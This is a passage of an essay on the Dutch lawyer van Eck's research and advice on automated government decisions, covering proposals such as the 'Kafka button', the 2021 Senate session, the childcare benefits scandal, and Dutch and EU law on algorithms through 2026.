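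The Council also wanted a human to reconsider automated decisions at the objection stage, and agencies to investigate whether an objection pointed to a wider problem. It cited a case from 2013, when average-speed cameras misclassified motorhomes and cars with bicycle racks as cars with trailers, which have a lower speed limit. The minister saw no way to correct the wrongful fines on his own initiative, so drivers had to appeal.

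Knops forwarded the advice to parliament without responding to the individual recommendations. Van Eck and colleagues report that in a later response, the government left it to agencies and legal practice to apply the existing principles of good administration.

### Discretion moves to the designers

In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion was moving from officials to system designers. In their 2018 article with van Eck, whose case studies supplied new evidence, they argue that the designers' discretion has since grown. Developers now also decide which agencies' systems to connect, which data to use and which gaps in the law to repair or leave alone.

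Their example is the Central Judicial Collection Agency, which collects traffic fines. It put a small group of developers in a separate building, within walking distance of the main operation, to think up new applications. Management has to approve their ideas, but in practice the developers steer much of the work. Data analysts have similar influence. At the Tax Administration, they look for patterns that help decide which returns get an extra check and which go through a "green lane" with little scrutiny.

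Even so, Zouridis and colleagues are not nostalgic for the old system. They recall that Dutch officials once gave female students smaller grants because women were supposed to be able to sew their own clothes.

Other researchers have questioned whether automation moves discretion away from officials. Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that officials in automated agencies keep room for interpretation, and that the computer merely hides it. Zouridis and colleagues accept that officials can still influence results through what they enter into the system, particularly in legally complex cases. They limit their claim to large agencies that make decisions in bulk, excluding schools, courts and social work. Their reply seems fair for child benefit, where most applications never reach an official. They also concede that ministers and senior managers keep formal authority over the system designers,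 and call for more research into how the two groups interact.

The Dutch article is more concrete. It proposes that decision rules have at least the legal status of policy rules, which an authority may not apply without considering whether the case calls for an exception. It also proposes that agencies be required to get outside advice on the rules before using them, which would force them to explain their interpretation of the law. From Denmark it takes the principle that an agency must build administrative law into a system from the start, with a documented assessment of the system's effect on good administration.

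Regular audits of samples would follow, and possibly an independent AI authority, a type of supervisor Knops had seen no need for. Van Eck and colleagues also suggested letting the National Ombudsman make binding recommendations about automated decisions. In a 2019 article, Goossens and his colleague Jurgen de Poorter likewise proposed a supervisor or compulsory impact assessments based on Canada's.

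### Principles for decisions across agencies

Van Eck also worked with Arjan Widlak and Rik Peeters during these years. In 2021 Widlak directed the Kafkabrigade, a foundation that studies dysfunctional bureaucracy and pays for this work from the margin on its commissioned research. In early 2018 he and Peeters published *De digitale kooi* ("The digital cage"), a book on improper administration through information systems. The Council of State cited the book as an example of a call for new digital rights. The Council thought such rights unnecessary because the existing principles could provide enough direction.

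The chapter the three wrote together, *Towards Principles of Good Digital Administration*, dates from around the end of 2019, though Röhl cites it as a 2021 publication in *Automated decision making and good administration*. They keep three established principles but add a requirement to each, because they think the principles fall short once agencies share data automatically. They prefer the term "network decisions" to "chain decisions" where agencies have no common task, fixed sequence or shared definitions.

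*Procedural completeness* supplements due process, meaning the citizen's ability to follow a decision and defend themselves against it. It requires the agency to be able to tell people which data it used, who owns those data and whether they are correct and up to date. Saskia lacked this information, and published decision rules alone would not have given it to her.

*Factual assessment* supplements accountability. An official who reviews a decision must assess the person's actual situation instead of checking the databases. In the authors' example, Simone bought a house in Amsterdam and received a property tax bill for a second one down the street. The municipality checked its own data and rejected her complaint after fourteen months. The land registry showed that an investment fund owned the other house.

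*Central correction* supplements proportionality by requiring someone to correct wrong data at the source and deal with the consequences at every agency that used them. In a third case, the Care Assessment Centre gave a hospital patient an eligibility date for long-term care that was well before the care began. The office that collects patients' contributions used this date and charged him 850 euros a month for three months of care he had not received. His son went to court and lost in 2018, because the judge held that the office could rely on the centre's data.

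That judgment shows how far the proposals go beyond current law. Widlak and colleagues argue that an agency is accountable for the data behind its decisions even when the data come from elsewhere, whereas the judge thought it unreasonable to make the collecting office check another agency's work. Both positions are understandable, since an office that had to verify every date itself would lose much of the benefit of sharing data, but the patient's family had no simple way to get the date corrected. Central correction would avoid this choice if it worked, because the office could keep relying on the data while somebody else repaired the damage, though Widlak and colleagues do not settle who that would be.

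They also acknowledge that human review has limits. An official who may overrule the computer can still accept its answer by default, as the staff in Amsterdam did, and some self-learning systems may have no explanation that a person could understand. Their three cases all involve administrative errors, which they chose because errors are the least disputed reason for departing from a rule. Cases are harder when all the data are correct but the result is still unreasonable, and an official has to decide what would be fair.

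## Radboud University, consultancy and advice to parliament, from 2021

By May 2021 van Eck was working at Radboud University in Nijmegen and as an adviser at the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners. It is unclear when she started either job or when she left Leiden. She said that month that an adviser comes in to solve the problem, but that she was less optimistic as an academic.

She later became a partner in the firm, the title she has in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Leden Algorithm Advisory Board*, an undated list of experts who advise the city on algorithms. In April 2026 her staff page at Radboud University listed her as a guest lecturer in the Tax Law Division who works on Fridays. Working one day a week suggests her main job is elsewhere, perhaps still at the consultancy, but this is not established. It is also unclear what she has published or presented since the start of 2025.

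In September 2021 van Eck was working on an evaluation of the Dutch act that implements the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR in principle forbids purely automated decisions with legal effects, so agencies that pay benefits by computer depend on exceptions such as Article 40 of the act. This article exempts decisions that involve no profiling and are necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, as the government explained in the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023).

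Radboud gave van Eck its Hermesdorf Talent Prize in 2021. According to Radboud University's *Hermesdorf Prize*, the award goes to a junior researcher whose work has had a significant social impact and who has shown some form of courage. The prize is named after the wartime rector who refused to present students with a declaration of loyalty to the German occupier. The jury's reasons for choosing van Eck are not established, but one story she tells would fit the award. While she worked at the Ministry of Finance, the Senate invited her to talk about her dissertation, and the ministry would let her go only if she kept to the state secretary's official line, which she did not share. A director-general later told her that the condition was nonsense and that she could have gone.

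### The Senate session of May 2021

Van Eck told that story to the Senate (Eerste Kamer) when it invited her again. The Senate's justice committee had set up a working group on AI in September 2020 to find out how a chamber that mainly reviews bills could oversee government algorithms. The group heard three academics in a closed meeting on 18 May 2021, recorded in the Senate's *Verslag van de besloten bijeenkomst van de werkgroep AI* (2021).

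Albert Meijer, a professor of public management at Utrecht who also chairs the Rotterdam board, advised the senators to regulate the practices around an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. He said police in Amsterdam had far more freedom to depart from their crime-prediction system than police in Berlin had with a similar one. The computer scientist Frank van Harmelen thought most problems came from the data. When one of his students removed gender from a set of job applications, the program began selecting on the last letter of the first name, because many Dutch women's names end in "a".

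Van Eck talked about ordinary programs that apply rules written by people. She said she called them AI because otherwise nobody would listen. After a bill passes both chambers, officials or software developers have to write it out line by line for a computer, without knowing whether they are still following the legislature's intention. Researchers internationally call the result "pseudo-legislation". In her view it belongs with the legislature, so the problem was partly the senators' own.

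She asked them to have every bill's feasibility test state how far, and in what way, a computer would carry out the law. She also wanted the decision rules to then appear in ordinary language on wetten.nl, the government's legislation website, beside the statute they implement. In 2018 she had wanted agencies to publish readable rules. The new proposal was more ambitious because it would give parliament a say in those rules, though she admitted it would also give parliament a great deal of work.

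Her other main request was documentation. Municipalities use a computer model to value homes for tax, and in the letter to the owner they say little more than that the valuation is "model-based". By her account, when a municipality tells the Supreme Court that it does not know what went into the computer, the court accepts that the municipality cannot produce what it does not have. Van Eck named no case, and her account is bleaker than the court's 2018 ruling, which confirmed the AERIUS duty of disclosure. Her account and the ruling could both be right if the duty covers only what an authority has kept, which would be a good argument for making authorities keep more.

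A more recent example was the emergency income support for self-employed people during the pandemic. The software company Centric joined the discussions in which the ministry worked out the scheme. Van Eck thought this was an excellent way to get money out quickly and would not have changed it. But she wanted to see the system design, which had to exist for anyone to program from it.

She also described how old software limits what parliament can decide. Some agencies still ran DOS systems, and an official at the Tax Administration had to open ten applications to get a full picture of a case. She said 70% of the budget went on old systems and maintenance. The Tweede Kamer receives "parameter letters" listing the figures in tax law that it can change without overloading the computers.

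The chair asked whether judges knew enough about this. Van Eck said they did not, because they look at one file at a time and do not see the causes behind it.

### What the Senate did with the advice

Three sessions for all senators followed in October 2021, with Arjan Widlak among the speakers. The Rathenau Instituut, which supported the working group, collected the results in *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming*. One option it lists is a statutory duty to explain algorithmic decisions, and it credits van Eck and the Tilburg professor Johan Wolswinkel with pointing out that France and Belgium already have such a duty. A French authority must disclose how and to what extent an algorithm contributed to a decision, the data used and their sources, and the parameters and their weight in the person's case. The note also warns that rule-based systems can be too large for anyone to explain easily,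 which was van Eck's main point in May.

The justice committee sent the note to the government in October 2022. In a reply of February 2023, also in the Eerste Kamer record, the state secretary welcomed most of the options and promised a good deal of policy. The state secretary also repeated the government's assumption, which van Eck had attacked, that human involvement would add little to "simple" decisions made in bulk. Van Eck had told the senators that she had never seen a simple decision tree, and that the Income Tax Act was complicated even before anyone turned it into code.

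The Senate debated the subject in March 2023 and obtained a commitment on strengthening the Awb. The Eerste Kamer's *Technische briefing commissie Digitalisering* (2025) shows that its digitalisation committee was still working on the subject two years later. Van Eck was one of about a dozen experts the committee consulted, and several others made similar recommendations.

### The Kafka button and a regulator for systems

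In September 2021 van Eck set out her own remedies in an interview with the website PONT Data&Privacy. Her example was a law under which people count as residents of a municipality if they live there "for the most part". A computer cannot apply those words, so a programmer turns them into a number, say 80 percent of the time.

Over a year, 80 percent is 292 days, so someone who spends 291 days in the municipality fails the test, although nobody would ordinarily deny that they live there for the most part. The same is true of someone who spends 200 days there and the rest in several other places. Only the number of days matters under the test, whereas an official could also consider that a person works abroad for months at a time while their family and home stay in the Netherlands.

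A fixed number has advantages, since people can predict the result and everyone gets the same test. Van Eck did not object to strict rules as such. In the Senate she cited the traffic fines act, in which the legislature itself chose to replace arguments about who was driving with a number plate and a speed. She advised parliament to record its reasons for such choices, so that a court can later see which interests it put first. With "80 percent", a programmer makes the choice, and the people it affects may never learn of it.

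In *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Mariette Lokin (2026) makes the related argument that a machine can decide according to rules but cannot reason legally. She thinks automation threatens the room that relatively open statutory rules leave for weighing interests in the individual case. Van Eck had recommended to the senators Lokin's work on drafting laws for automation.

Van Eck argues that every automated decision system should have a "Kafka button", which would let an official depart from the program in an exceptional case. The general hardship clause she proposed in 2018 would give officials the legal power to do this, and the button would give them the technical means. Many systems lack such a button, so officials who want to help cannot. She told the senators that officials also need to feel free to use it, which is difficult if their managers judge them by the number of cases they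 process.

The government was working on a "no wrong door" principle for errors that had spread between agencies. Citizens could report a problem to any agency, which would then have to trace it through the chain itself. Van Eck welcomed this and expected it to simplify the system once officials were sent from one counter to the next instead of citizens. But citizens would still have to discover and report the errors. She would rather have the government actively repair errors at one central point.

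Van Eck found it strange to expect citizens and judges to understand algorithms, which is a profession in itself. She proposed a legal duty of care for agencies and a regulator to review whole systems against the statutes they implement. A judge could then assume the system was sound and look only at what had gone wrong in the individual decision. Her proposal for a duty of care dates back at least to a 2020 article she wrote with T.L.J. Drouen, which Verboeket and van den Brink cite.

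A specialist regulator with time and access might well understand a program better than a judge can. But judges might treat the regulator's approval of the program as proof that a decision was right. A program that works well for nearly everyone can pass a review and still produce a wrong decision for the person in court. So the judge would still need to know how the program handled that person's case.

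Van Eck also asked fellow lawyers to argue data protection and administrative law together, since courts can develop the connection only if somebody brings the cases. She said that lawyers almost never use the GDPR when litigating about administrative decisions, or administrative law when litigating about the GDPR. Her own dissertation had set data protection aside. The GDPR's right to an explanation of automated processes might provide the information that an administrative appeal needs.

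The Dutch court system makes this harder because someone who wants to challenge both a decision and the automated system behind it may have to go to two courts. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that challenges to individual decisions go to the administrative courts, while challenges to the use of the system itself go to the civil courts. The 2020 case against SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, was a civil case about the right to privacy, while AERIUS was an administrative case.

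### The childcare benefits scandal

The Benefits Office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In an undated Radboud University interview, *Who do you trust with your personal data?*, van Eck says it is too easy to blame the algorithm. In her account, news of fraud came out, parliament demanded action, and policymakers and programmers built an algorithm to help find the fraudsters. Everyone then took its output as true. Choices made by a handful of people got thousands of others labelled as fraudsters.

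This is the same mistake Weizenbaum saw in the users of ELIZA, with much worse consequences. It explains why suspicion fell on so many innocent people and why officials did not question it, but it explains less well why the consequences were so severe. The Benefits Office often reclaimed a full year's benefit over a small error, which would have ruined some families even if the algorithm had been perfectly accurate. The Council of State accepted the reading of the law behind this practice until October 2019.

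In the Eerste Kamer session, Van Eck said that she and other administrative lawyers, including some judges, were asking themselves whether scholars should have detected the scandal much earlier.

### Dutch law in 2026

In 2024 the government consulted the public on a draft bill to strengthen the safeguards in the Awb and on a discussion paper about whether the Awb needed extra rules for algorithmic decisions. The discussion paper drew sixteen responses, which State Secretary van Marum (2025) summarised for parliament on 11 July 2025 in the letter *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*. The letter cites van Eck's note on the AERIUS ruling but proposes no specific rules for algorithms. It announces further research and meetings with agencies, legal aid providers and the courts.

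The draft bill would advance van Eck's proposals more, although it covers administrative decisions in general. PONT Data&Privacy's *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb* (2025) explains it article by article. The most important change would let an authority depart from a mandatory statutory rule if the result were disproportionate to the legislature's aim. This resembles the hardship clause and might help the separated couples who still count as benefit partners. According to the explanatory notes, the change also applies to automated decisions, but only where the authority knows of the special circumstances. The databases usually don't record these, so in practice the change would mostly help people who object.

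Every decision would also have to include contact details for an official who knows the subject and can see the file. People could then explain their circumstances to that official, who would still need a Kafka button to do much about them, and the bill does not appear to require one.

The bill would make it easier for authorities to correct obvious mistakes, at a citizen's request or on their own initiative. This could work well for a bug or a faulty data link within one agency. It falls short of the central correction that van Eck wanted, because it does not oblige anyone to repair the decisions that other agencies have based on the mistake. The government has been more active in showing people where their data go. According to van Marum, a public website now explains which personal data agencies use for their decisions and where the data come from. A new standard for recording data use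 should also make it possible to trace data through a chain. Such tracing would have helped the woman with the stolen car find the police message, though she would still have had to persuade each agency to act on it.

The bill would require reasons that the reader can understand. It is unclear whether these would have to cover the algorithm, and PONT Data&Privacy calls the omission a missed opportunity. A group of scholars including Lokin had proposed a clearer duty: an authority would have to explain in plain language which data and decision rules it used. They also suggested a public register of decision rules, which resembles van Eck's idea for wetten.nl. Van Marum promised to examine such proposals but kept the duty to explain out of this bill. The bill was still a draft in the summer of 2025, and it is unclear whether the government has since sent it to parliament.

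In 2021 van Eck was "very happy" that the draft European AI regulation covered rule-based algorithms and treated benefit decisions as high-risk. However, the final text excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann point out that, as a result, only 13 of the 273 algorithms that ministries had identified as affecting citizens count as high-risk AI. The programs in van Eck's dissertation would probably fall outside the regulation for the same reason.

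Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, both members of the Tweede Kamer, want to fill part of this gap with their own bill. It would require agencies to test risk-profiling algorithms for discrimination and publish the results. This would address one of the main problems in the childcare benefits scandal, but it would not cover a program that only calculates child benefit. The Netherlands also does not yet have the kind of regulator van Eck described. Since 2023 the data protection authority has had a directorate for algorithms, which identifies risks and coordinates and supports other supervisors but does not check each system against the law.

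The public algorithm register, which the government launched in December 2022, has come furthest in practice. But it describes algorithms in general terms, and agencies have no general legal duty to use it. In October 2026 government auditors reported on 37 entries by ten central government organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises their findings. The administrative fields were nearly always in order. The field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only advantages, and the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries at all.

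The auditors also examined the government's guidance on using algorithms responsibly, which brings together the legal requirements and tools such as the human rights impact assessment. Six of the eight organisations they studied barely knew of it. Some municipalities had told Van Eck in 2021 that they were tired of the words "impact assessment" and feared that ticking off a form would replace the discussion they wanted about whether a system was necessary.

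Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought from private companies, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. The auditors advised the Ministry of the Interior to issue clear guidelines.
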